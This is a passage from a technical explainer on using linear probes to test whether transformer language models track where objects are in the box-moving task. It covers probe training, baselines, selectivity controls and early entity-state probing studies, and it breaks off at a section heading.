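# Probing transformers for the current location of entities: local and global state

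## What does it mean to track where things are, and where could a transformer keep the answer?

Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of where objects are, or what condition they are in, as a text describes changes. Someone following a recipe does this when they know that the eggs are now in the batter, although the word "eggs" appeared only once, several steps ago. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, treat this ability as a prerequisite for understanding long texts. Researchers study it in language models (programs that predict how a text continues) in two ways. They can ask the model about the final situation and score its answer, or they can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, and train a linear probe on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts where an object is from the activations alone. If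 the probe succeeds, the information was present where the activations were recorded. What else a success shows, and what a failure shows, depends on the task, the model's architecture and where in the model the researcher recorded the activations.

### The box task

Much of this work uses a miniature world that Kim and Schuster designed, with seven boxes and 100 everyday objects, such as a book, a rock and a brain. No box holds more than three objects. A text describes the initial contents of the boxes, then a series of operations, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, called the queried box. The model must complete the sentence with that box's contents.

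Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, illustrate the task with a short case. At the start every box holds one object, except Box 2, which holds two. Three operations follow, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". The state develops like this:

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Boxes 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar | television, brain, book, pin |
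| "Put the watch into Box 1" | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar | no change |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2" | apple | peach, watch | clock | no change |
| "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock | no change |

The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order. No sentence lists these three together. The peach comes from the opening description, the watch from the first operation and the apple from the last. Removing the jar does not affect Box 1. A local state is a single cell of the table, usually the one for the queried box, and the global state is a whole row, which gives the location of every object.

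The operations have fixed meanings. "Put" adds an object that was not in any box. "Remove" takes an object out of its box and so out of the world. A single "Move" sentence takes an object out of one box and adds it to another.

Kim and Schuster wanted a test that a model could not pass by using general knowledge or a single telling word. A model may have learned from its training text that eggs often end up in bowls, and the word "drain" is enough to show that a beaker is empty, whatever it held before. In the box world, knowing what a brain is doesn't help a model guess that it is in Box 4, and no operation empties a box all at once. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios of twelve operations each and asked about all seven boxes before the first operation and after each one, which comes to 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario. Each operation affects at most two boxes, so there are always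 some questions about boxes that no operation has touched, and a model can answer those correctly by copying the opening description. They therefore sorted their results by the number of operations that had affected the box in question.

### Where the state could be

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and a second step processes each vector on its own. Both steps add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,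 2021). The model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the running example, whatever makes "peach" a likely continuation must therefore be in the residual stream at the final "the" after the last layer.

In decoder-only models such as GPT and Llama, a causal mask restricts attention so that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. When the model processes the first "Box 1", in the opening description, it computes a vector that no later sentence can change, so the vector is the same whether the next operation adds a watch to Box 1 or takes the peach out of it. The model must therefore either store an updated record of Box 1 at some later position or assemble it when the question comes.

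A transformer could keep the answer at several later positions. The "1" in the sentence about the watch could store the fact that Box 1 now holds a peach and a watch, since all the information needed to work that out appears to the left of that token. The "1" at the end of the move sentence could likewise store all three objects, and the "0" in the same sentence could store the fact that Box 0 is now empty. No operation touches Boxes 3 to 6, so whatever the model stored at their first mention stays accurate. A model that worked like this would spread the current state across the text, storing each box's contents at the latest mention of that box. It might instead gather everything in one place, such as the full stop after the last operation, but then a single vector would have to hold the contents of all seven boxes.

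The model could instead wait for the query before working out where things are. Tang and colleagues point out that a decoder-only model cannot track the queried box in particular until the query names it. Any earlier updating has to cover boxes that the query may not name.

The wording of the text affects which positions can hold the answer. In Kim and Schuster's texts, the opening description has the form "Box 1 contains the apple". The number comes before the object, so under a causal mask the vector at "1" cannot encode the apple. Tang and colleagues changed the sentence to "The apple is in Box 1", so that the object always precedes the number and the number's position has access to both. The change also blocks a shortcut, since with the older wording a model could find the earlier occurrence of "Box 1 contains the" and repeat the word that followed it.

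Depth also limits tracking, because information travels only upward through the layers within one pass. Suppose the record of Box 1 after the move builds on a record that the model stored at the put sentence, which in turn builds on a record from the opening description. Each step takes at least one layer, and the number of layers is fixed. According to the theoretical studies that Tang and colleagues review, writing out the reasoning loosens this limit, because every intermediate result becomes part of the text and is available again from the bottom layer up.

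An encoder has no causal mask, so every position can draw on every other, and the vector at the first mention of a box can reflect an operation ten sentences later. T5 and BART each have an encoder of this kind in front of a decoder. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed these two models for the states of seven beakers of coloured liquid. Its findings about the encoder's vectors at the words for a beaker do not carry over to the same words in a decoder-only model, where the mask prevents a position from drawing on later text.

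### What "local" and "global" leave out

A probe has a label, which is the thing it must predict, and a reading position, which is the place (or set of places) whose activations it receives. The label may cover one box or all of them. Quite separately, the probe may receive one position or many. The words "local" and "global" tend to blur the two, as though a probe for the global state must also survey the whole text. All four combinations are possible:

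| | Probe reads one position | Probe reads many positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Label covers one box** | Is the watch in the queried box? Read from the final "the" (the local probe of Tang and colleagues) | Is the watch in Box 1? Read from all mentions of Box 1 taken together (a hypothetical case) |
| **Label covers all boxes** | Which box holds the watch, if any does? Read from the final "the" (the global probe of Tang and colleagues) | What does each of the seven beakers hold? Read from encodings spread over the description (Li, Nye and Andreas) |

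The best-known local and global probes, from Tang and colleagues, are both in the left-hand column. Both take as input the vector at the last token before the answer, and they differ only in their labels. If the global probe fails, a linear classifier cannot recover the location of every object from that vector. The failure would not rule out a state spread across the latest mentions of the boxes, because the probe never receives those positions. Tang and colleagues also trained single-position probes at the box numbers inside the operation sentences, where each label covers only that box.

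### How well models answer

Kim and Schuster gave each model two worked examples and counted an answer as correct only if it listed every object in the box and no others. They compared the models with a fairly demanding baseline that picks up to three objects at random from those that had appeared in the same clause as the box. The main comparison covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Flan-T5. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed, and it still gave the full contents correctly in more than 25% of cases after seven operations on the box. The other models mostly repeated the opening description. A small T5 model learned the task almost perfectly once the researchers trained it on examples, so model size alone does not explain the failures.

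They also tried an operation that moves the contents of one box into another without naming any object. GPT-3.5 started above the baseline but fell quickly towards it as the number of operations grew. This variant is harder to solve with a shortcut. When the text names each object that moves, a model can do well by finding the last sentence about an object, since that sentence determines where it is. Without the names, the model has to track what was in the box.

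Kim and Schuster suspected that GPT-3.5 tracked entities better because it had seen a great deal of program code in training. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this more fairly by comparing open models with versions of the same models that had been further trained on code. The code-trained versions did clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion, but only slightly better for the smallest Llama 2 and for Gemma. Additional training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. The best model, an instruction-tuned Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached 64.9% on boxes that at least one operation had affected. Scores for these boxes need to be reported separately because an overall score can hide poor performance on them. The original Llama 7B, one of the weaker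 models, scored 28.67% overall, but 97.93% on untouched boxes and 4.34% on the rest.

On this evidence, entity tracking looked like an ability of large models trained on a lot of code. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that the box task created this impression, because it is more like executing a program than reading. They wrote templates for short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves things between a drawer, a basket, a box and a bag. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects across four places. In the explicit version, the model or person states where an object ended up. In the implicit version, people choose between two answers, and the researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations, only one of which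 fits the story.

Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people and tested them on the first four levels, giving them at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer. Average accuracy was 75.3% on the explicit version and 79.3% on the implicit one. Accuracy fell as complexity increased, dropping on the explicit version from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Among the Pythia models, an open family in many sizes, accuracy on the implicit version rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron estimate that the models reach human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, at around 70 billion parameters, had near-perfect accuracy at every level of complexity. Replacing real nouns with invented ones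 changed the scores by no more than three percentage points, so the models were not simply relying on where keys and scarves usually are.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the view that tracking needs 13 billion parameters and hundreds of billions of tokens of code, at least if "tracking" covers stories of this kind. The comparison with humans seems less secure. The human averages exclude anyone who scored below 50% on a version, which raises them somewhat. In some of the printed examples of the implicit version, the wrong continuation involves a place that does not occur in the story, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring words already in the text. Drożdż and Heilbron also ask where an object is, while the box task asks what a box contains. The last sentence about an object usually gives its location, but a model must combine several sentences to say what Box 1 contains.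 Both of the open model families they used had some code in their training data, so their results do not settle what role code plays.

Longer chains of updates still cause trouble when a model has to answer immediately. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that gemma-4-26b, following three to five objects as they swapped places, was always right after one swap, right in 88 to 94% of cases after two, and right in only 40 to 75% after three or four. It could always report the last swap, so it had access to the events but went wrong in updating the locations. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models follow people's scores in a game through three to seven changes. The models gave the right score in 31.7% of cases when they had almost no room for written steps, and in 88.0% when they had more room and were told to write the steps out.

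Even a perfect score would not show how a model holds the state. A model might track incrementally, revising its record of the boxes after each operation and looking up Box 1 when the question comes. Or it could keep no such record and, only at the final "the", look back for every object that some sentence connects with Box 1, leaving out any that a later operation took away. Both procedures complete the running example with the peach, the watch and the apple. A transformer is well equipped for the second because, as Kim and Schuster remark, it can look back at any token within its context window. Hou and colleagues conclude that final answers cannot show whether models maintain states or recompute them, and Drożdż and Heilbron concede the same about their own results. But after the apple has moved and before anyone has asked about Box 1, only a model that tracks incrementally has an up-to-date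 record of that box somewhere in its activations.

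## How is a location probe trained and scored?

### From texts to a trained probe

Training and scoring a location probe takes many texts whose true state is known. In the box world, a program draws the initial contents and the operations at random, writes the sentences and updates a table of the boxes after each operation, so nobody has to label the texts by hand. For their local and global probes, Tang and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of twelve operations, with put, remove and move equally likely at each step. They cut each sequence off after every operation and asked about each of the seven boxes, which gave 5,000 × 12 × 7 = 420,000 texts. They assigned 45% of the data to training, 10% to development and 45% to testing, and drew random subsets of about 5,000 texts for the probes.

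The researcher runs the language model on each text and saves the residual stream at one token position after one layer. This is a vector h of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In the running example, h could be the residual stream at the final "the" after layer 20. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed, so training the probe cannot alter the activations under study. The probe receives only h, so its only access to the sentence about the watch is through whatever information the model carried into h.

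A linear probe is a single formula. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, with W for their matrix A, it is

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has a row of d weights for each possible answer, and b has an offset for each. To score an answer, the probe multiplies the answer's row by h entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the offset. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If a probe for the apple gives "Box 1" a score of 3, "not present" 1 and each of the six other boxes 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and six 1s, which add up to 28.8. The probability of Box 1 is then 20.1/28.8, or about 70%.

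Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer. The apple is in Box 1, so the loss is 0.36. If the apple had been in no box, the loss would have been 2.36, because the probe assigned that answer a probability of only 9%. Tang and colleagues minimised the loss with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. They made 64 passes through the training texts in batches of 1,024, or about 320 updates for 5,000 texts, and did not penalise large weights.

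Tang and colleagues also weighted each class in the loss by the inverse of its frequency, which affects the scores a good deal. They did this because any one object is missing from most texts, so without weights a probe could achieve a low average loss by always giving "not present" a high probability, whatever h contains. If the watch is in a box in 8% of the texts, and equally often in each box, then "not present" is correct 92% of the time and "Box 1" only about 1.1% of the time. A text with the watch in Box 1 therefore counts about 80 times as much as a text without the watch. The weighting pushes the probe towards finding the rare cases, but it also reduces the penalty for placing an absent object in a box.

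Researchers score probes on texts that they kept out of training, because a probe can fit its training texts without finding any information about location. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 vectors, even a random one, unless the vectors all lie in one hyperplane. In Qwen3-4B, which Yang (2026) studied in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, d is 2,560, so a linear probe could memorise the labels of more than 2,500 texts.

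The test texts should also differ enough from the training texts. In the box world, seven texts can share the same story and differ only in the box number at the end. If these seven are split between training and testing, a global probe can score well by recognising the story. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) avoids this by keeping texts built from the same template together when it splits the data. Yang tested on containers that were absent from the training texts. Objects in the box task can't be held out this way when each object has its own probe, because an unseen object would have no probe.

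The researcher trains and scores a new probe for each layer in the same way, then plots the score against depth. The researcher should use the development texts to choose the best layer, because choosing it by its score on the test texts would inflate the result.

### The labels for the running example

Tang and colleagues trained three sets of 100 probes on the vector at the final "the", with one probe per object in each set. For the text that ends in "Box 1 contains the", the labels are as follows:

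| Set | What each probe predicts | Correct labels | Weights in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | which of the seven boxes holds the object, or "not present" | Box 1: peach, watch, apple; Box 2: clock; Box 3: television; Box 4: brain; Box 5: book; Box 6: pin; not present: the other 92 | 800d |
| Local | whether the object is in the queried box | present: peach, watch, apple; absent: the other 97 | 200d |
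| Mention | whether the text has named the object | named: the same eight objects and the jar; not named: the other 91 | 200d |

The jar has the global label "not present", although it appears in the text, because the second operation removed it from the world. If the last sentence were about Box 2 instead, the global and mention labels would stay the same, but the local labels for the peach, the watch and the apple would change to absent, and the one for the clock would change to present.

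A global probe chooses between eight answers, so it has eight rows of d weights, and the full set has 100 × 8 × d weights plus 800 offsets. A binary probe has two rows, so each binary set has 100 × 2 × d weights plus 200 offsets. One row would be enough for a binary probe, since only the difference between the two scores matters. At a width of 2,560, the global set has about two million weights and each binary set about half a million. Each layer has its own weights.

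### Why accuracy misleads

Nine objects appear in the running example, and eight are in boxes at the end. A global probe that ignored h and always output "not present" would be correct for 92 of 100 objects, and a local probe that always output "absent" would be correct for 97. Both scores are high even though neither probe uses any information from h.

Tang and colleagues therefore also report non-trivial accuracy, which counts only the objects that the text has named. This works well for the global probes. Only one of the nine named objects, the jar, is in no box, so always answering "not present" now scores 1 in 9, or 11%. The measure helps much less with the local probes. Six of the nine named objects are outside Box 1, so always answering "absent" still scores 6 in 9, or 67%. The measure is useless for mention probes, because every named object has the same label and always answering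 "named" scores 100%.

Non-trivial accuracy means different things for the two kinds of location probe. Tang and colleagues put chance at about 12% for the global probes and about 50% for the local ones, based on uniform guessing among eight or two answers. But always answering "absent" beats uniform guessing on the local labels, and its advantage grows as the text gets longer. If the queried box held one object and the text had named ten, "absent" would be right nine times out of ten. This strategy does less well in the running example because Box 1 is full.

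Precision and recall solve this problem by ignoring the easy correct answers. Precision is the share of the probe's "present" outputs that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the probe finds. Here is how some simple rules perform on the local labels for Box 1:

| Rule | Accuracy, all 100 objects | Accuracy, nine named objects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
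| Every object is absent | 97% | 6/9 | undefined | 0/3 |
| Every named object is present | 94% | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/3 |
| Nothing has changed since the opening description | 98% | 7/9 | 1/1 | 1/3 |

The rule that nothing has changed has the best accuracy of the three in both columns, but its recall is low because it finds only the peach. Calling every named object present finds everything but is wrong two times in three. A researcher therefore needs both accuracy and recall.

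A global probe is scored the same way, one box at a time. If the probes place the peach, the watch and the jar in Box 1, but only two of the three belong there and the apple is missing, precision and recall for Box 1 are both two thirds.

In one experiment on CodeLlama-13B, with probes at the box numbers inside the operation sentences, Tang and colleagues measured a non-trivial accuracy of 88% but a recall of 29% and a precision of 13%. Most of the objects these probes predicted to be in a box were in another box or in none. The class weights probably contributed to this, since they penalize a missed object far more than a false positive.

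### What else could produce a good score

Even a probe with high precision and recall may rely on something other than a record of the current state. Some alternatives involve only the text, so a researcher can test them without examining the model's internals. One is the rule that nothing has changed. Li, Nye and Andreas used it as a baseline for their beakers in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), along with a second baseline that always predicts an entity's most frequent final state. They point out that the first baseline also tests for overlap in wording, because a beaker's true final state repeats the words of the opening description only if the beaker has not changed. Applied to the global labels of the running example, the rule is right about six of the nine named objects and wrong about the apple, the jar and the watch. Researchers therefore need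 to report probe scores, like the models' answers, separately for changed and unchanged boxes.

The mention probe is a different kind of baseline, which tests whether the vector distinguishes the objects in the story from the other objects in the dataset. If mention probes succeed and global probes fail, the vector represents the objects but not the binding of each object to its box.

Association is harder to rule out. In the running example, a rule that collects every object named with Box 1 returns the peach, the watch and the apple, which is the correct answer. A correct answer about Box 1 is therefore not evidence that the model has processed the operations in order, or even that it distinguishes "put" from "remove". Box 2 is a better test because the object most recently named with it, the jar, is no longer there.

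Yang built a test set on this principle. The texts describe containers that are empty or hold a red, blue, green or yellow liquid, and actions that fill or empty them. In the conflict cases, the last state word in the text differs from the current state of the container being probed. Across three datasets, a probe at layer 4 of 36 predicted the true state in 24 to 27% of these cases, while probes trained on permuted labels scored 18 to 22%. Yang had set a standard of 80% in advance. The true state was at best faintly readable at that layer, and Yang concludes that the data neither establish nor rule out that the early layers mostly carry surface wording. At layer 28, the probe scored 83%, against 21% for random labels, but this was on held-out texts in general, which are an easier test than the conflict cases because the latest state word is often the right answer.

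A classifier can also take raw text or the activations of an untrained network as input. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) trained probes to read a model's estimate of a hidden, changing state and compared them with two such baselines, the last eight tokens and an untrained network. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from randomised models. A transformer with random weights still mixes the vectors of earlier words into later positions, so its activations should retain some trace of which objects the text has named.

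*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises the same issue for probes that recover facts about space and time from the names of real entities. Its baseline uses vectors trained on Wikipedia, which reflect how words occur together. The language models outperform this baseline, but the study argues that high accuracy alone could not distinguish knowledge of the world from word association. The box world rules out associations from outside the text but not those within it, so cases like the jar are useful.

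### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang were worried that a probe might learn its task from its own training labels and owe little to the model. They studied parts of speech. A probe received a word's vector from ELMo, an older language model built on recurrent networks, and predicted one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For a control task they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog", for instance, might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

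selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer raised the score on the real tags by 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise.

Selectivity also separated a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second but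 clearly lower selectivity, so the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two layers.

This control does not transfer directly to the box task. If every object had one fixed random box, the probe for the watch would have the same label in every text, and it could score 100% by using a large offset and ignoring h. Selectivity would then be zero or below, however good the probe was. More generally, Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences.

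Shuffling the labels between texts avoids the problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for three small state-tracking tasks, training each control probe on complete label sequences from other texts. On the task involving the six possible orders of three items, control accuracy stayed close to 17.7%, the accuracy achievable from sequence position alone, while the real probe on a transformer reached 93.8%.

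Position can be a serious confound, because a label may be more common early or late in a text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

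A similar control for boxes would shuffle the watch's labels only among stories that mention the watch and have the same number of operations. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn how often the watch ends up in each box or in none, but not where it is in a particular story. Any advantage of the real probe over this control would have to come from information about the particular story.

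For worlds with explicit rules, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, propose a comparison that uses labels that would be correct if the operations meant something else, rather than random labels. In the box world, these could be the labels that result if "move" leaves an object where it was. A probe that did the tracking itself, from a neutral record of the words, should be able to learn either set of rules, so higher accuracy under the real rules would indicate that the model had contributed to the tracking. This holds only if the altered rules are no harder to learn than the real ones. Formally, that condition is defined using a second language model trained in the altered world, so researchers studying a large model will usually have to argue for it rather than measure it. Jin and Rinard developed the method on a small transformer trained on programs that steer a robot around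 a grid, and they report that the model represented the robot's intermediate states.

### How powerful should the probe be?

A probe with a hidden layer can detect patterns that a linear probe cannot, and researchers disagree about whether that is an advantage. Suppose h contained the watch's location and, separately, the number of the queried box. The local label would then depend on whether the two match. A linear probe cannot test for a match, because its score just adds a contribution from the location to one from the query. With only Boxes 1 and 2, the two matching cases (location 1 with query 1, location 2 with query 2) have the same total score as the two non-matching cases, since both totals contain the same four contributions. The probe therefore cannot put both matching cases above its threshold and both others below it. A hidden layer makes this separation easy. If a linear local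 probe succeeds, the model has already done the matching, but if a non-linear probe succeeds, the probe may have done it.

The main argument for simple probes is that a more complex probe may learn a distinction itself instead of reading it from the model. Hewitt and Liang found a small example of this when they compared the errors of linear and non-linear probes. The non-linear probe often tagged a word like "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so much less. They suspect that the non-linear probe combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the word's status as a name, into a distinction that the model may not encode.

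Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). By Belinkov's account, they argue that if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations hold about a property, the most complex probe gives the best estimate, because a weaker one can only miss information. They also criticise Hewitt and Liang's random labels. In real language "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for that task therefore memorises the tags, and they object that such a task is nothing like language.

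Their position is consistent, but asking only whether the information is there is too easy a test for entity tracking. Every object's location follows from the text, so if h preserved the text completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data could recover the story from h and do the tracking itself. It would succeed even on a model that had tracked nothing. *Excess Separability* (2026) also concludes from this literature that accuracy means little until the researcher has stated what to compare it with.

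Other researchers measure complexity instead of limiting it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov calculate how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The count reflects both the quality of the predictions and the effort needed to reach them, so a large probe that memorises random labels can have high accuracy but still require a long message. Some researchers hardly fit anything and subtract the average vector of one class from that of the other. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that control tasks do not carry over unchanged to probes of this kind, because researchers cannot vary their capacity. Belinkov advises measuring complexity to find out how easy a property is to extract, and intervening on the model to find out whether the model uses it.

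Linear classifiers seem well suited to location probes, since the aim is to test whether the model itself has computed the state. But their failures are harder to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, and concludes that a linear probe can fail even when the structure is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise attributes a low score to either missing information or a probe that is not expressive enough. Training a second probe with a hidden layer helps to distinguish these explanations. In *Refit the Probe*, one comparison on a transformer gave 0.961 for the linear probe and 0.969 for the non-linear one. In models trained towards a different target, where the linear probe did badly, adding a hidden layer recovered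 nothing more.

A probe may also fail because it had too few training examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* observes that control tasks test whether a positive result is trustworthy, and it works out a detection threshold for deciding when a negative result is meaningful. In the box task, if the watch is in a box in 8% of 5,000 training texts, its global probe has to fit thousands of weights per answer from 400 texts, or about 57 per box. The local probe for the watch also has about 57 positive examples, because the question concerns the watch's box in about one case out of seven, but it has to learn only one distinction rather than which of seven boxes holds the watch. The generator can supply hundreds of thousands of texts, so a researcher can train the global probes on increasingly large subsets and see whether their score levels off.

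## What did the first entity-state probes find at the words that name the entities?

Before the box task existed, researchers looked for the states of entities in models' encodings of recipes, chemistry experiments and text adventures. The best-known of these studies decodes state from the vectors at the words for an entity, such as "the first beaker", rather than from the vector at the end of the text. Later analyses showed that many of its correct answers were easy, which weakened what had looked like good evidence of tracking.

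### Reading the state off a finished encoding

In *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, Gupta and Durrett (2019) worked mainly with recipes. A model had to predict whether each step involved each ingredient. This is easy if the step names the ingredient, but harder if, for example, eggs went into a batter earlier and the step mentions only the batter. Their main model was the original GPT, a left-to-right transformer from OpenAI, which they trained further on 600 annotated recipes.

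In the first design, called post-conditioning, GPT encodes the steps with no indication of which ingredient the question will be about. A small classifier then combines GPT's output with a vector for the ingredient. One version uses the output at a special token after the text. The other uses a weighted average of the outputs at all tokens, with weights that depend on the ingredient. If GPT's output had captured what happens to each ingredient, either classifier should have been able to extract it. The two versions reached accuracies of 72.3% and 70.6%, below the 74.7% reached by a rule that counts an ingredient as involved in every step from its first mention onwards.

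Gupta and Durrett then put the ingredient's name before the recipe and ran GPT again for each ingredient, which raised accuracy to 84.2%. They attribute the gain to the fact that every token's vector can now depend on the ingredient. That is probably only part of the reason, because two variants with the name after the steps still reached 81.3% and 83.7%. Most of the gain seems to come from having the name anywhere in GPT's input, which lets GPT's own attention layers pick out information about that ingredient.

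These classifiers were not strictly probes, because GPT's weights changed during training. That makes the weak result for post-conditioning more informative, since training could have led GPT to store the state of every ingredient but apparently did not. The better result is not clear evidence of tracking either. A model that received only the current step and the ingredient's name was right 74.4% of the time. Removing the verbs from the recipes lowered the best model's score by 5.5 points, while removing all the other ingredients lowered it by 1.9. The model was right only 51% of the time in the 1,049 cases where an ingredient came back into use as part of a mixture. Gupta and Durrett conclude that the model relied largely on verbs and on direct mentions of the ingredient.

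### Beakers, rooms and a probe in three parts

Two years later, Li, Nye and Andreas looked for entity states in the frozen encoders of BART and T5. They took their idea of a state from dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics that describes a text's meaning by the situations it leaves possible. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes it true that the chest contains the key and false that it contains an apple, but leaves open whether somebody has eaten the apple. An information state assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to every such proposition. They trained the probe to recover these values from the encoder's vectors.

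The first entity-state probes used two datasets, Alchemy and TextWorld. Alchemy describes the contents of seven beakers in a fixed form, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Kim and Schuster give a shortened example with three beakers, where the first has 1 green, the second 2 red and the third 3 red, and the instructions are "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1. Mix." The first beaker should then hold four units of brown liquid. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. For TextWorld, the probe had to recover properties, such as whether a door is locked, and relations, such as whether a key is in a chest.

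Li, Nye and Andreas first trained both models to continue these texts, with no labels for the states. They then froze the encoder and trained the probe, which has three parts:

- The proposition embedder turns each possible answer into a vector. It writes the answer as a sentence, such as "the first beaker has 4 brown", runs the sentence through the same encoder and averages the vectors of its tokens.
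- The localizer selects the vectors that the probe may read and averages them. In Alchemy, these come from the beaker's opening description, here "the first beaker has 1 green". In TextWorld, they come from all mentions of the entity, or of both entities for a relation.
- The classifier compares the two. In Alchemy, it gives an answer with embedding e the score e · (Wm + b), where m is the localizer's average and the matrix W and offset b are the only trained parts. The answer with the highest score wins. In TextWorld, a similar formula chooses between "true", "false" and "unknown".

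The language model's own encoder supplies the probe's vector for each answer, whereas the linear probes for the box task learn a separate row of weights for each answer. When a small trained network instead computed the answer vectors from plain lists of colours and amounts, BART's accuracy on single beakers fell from 75.0% to 45.7%.

### One beaker or all seven

Li, Nye and Andreas report two scores. The first is the share of entities (or pairs of entities, in TextWorld) whose full state the probe predicts correctly. The second is the share of texts in which it does this for every entity or pair.

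| | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 without training on these texts | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe on a model trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
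| Rule: nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Rule: each entity's most frequent final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The two scores differ so much because one mistake about any entity makes the whole state count as wrong. A probe that was right about each beaker 75.5% of the time, independently of the others, would be right about all seven 14.0% of the time (0.755⁷). T5's actual score is 14.3%. In TextWorld, 20 independent judgements, each right 96.9% of the time, would all be right about 53% of the time.

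Mistakes are not always independent, though. The rule that nothing has changed is correct for 62.7% of beakers but never for a whole Alchemy state, because the instructions nearly always change at least one beaker. BART's whole-state score is 7.6%, lower than the 13.3% that independent mistakes would produce, so its mistakes must affect more texts than independent ones would.

The whole-state score is the relevant measure for the global state, and in Alchemy it is low. The probe recovered the correct state of all seven beakers from T5's encodings in about one text out of seven. On single beakers, T5 also beat the baselines only modestly, by 12.8 points over the rule that nothing has changed and 10.6 over a network with random weights. Li, Nye and Andreas point out that most of this advantage comes from the models' general training on ordinary text, since T5 scores almost as well on single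 beakers without any training on Alchemy. But training on Alchemy more than tripled T5's whole-state score, from 4.3% to 14.3%.

The linear probe may have missed some of the information in the encodings. A BART decoder trained to write out the final state from the encoder's vectors got the whole state right for 53.5% of Alchemy texts, and for none when the encoder had random weights. Li, Nye and Andreas take this as a sign that the encoder may represent part of the state non-linearly. However, a probe this powerful might have done some of the tracking itself.

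### Which words carry the state

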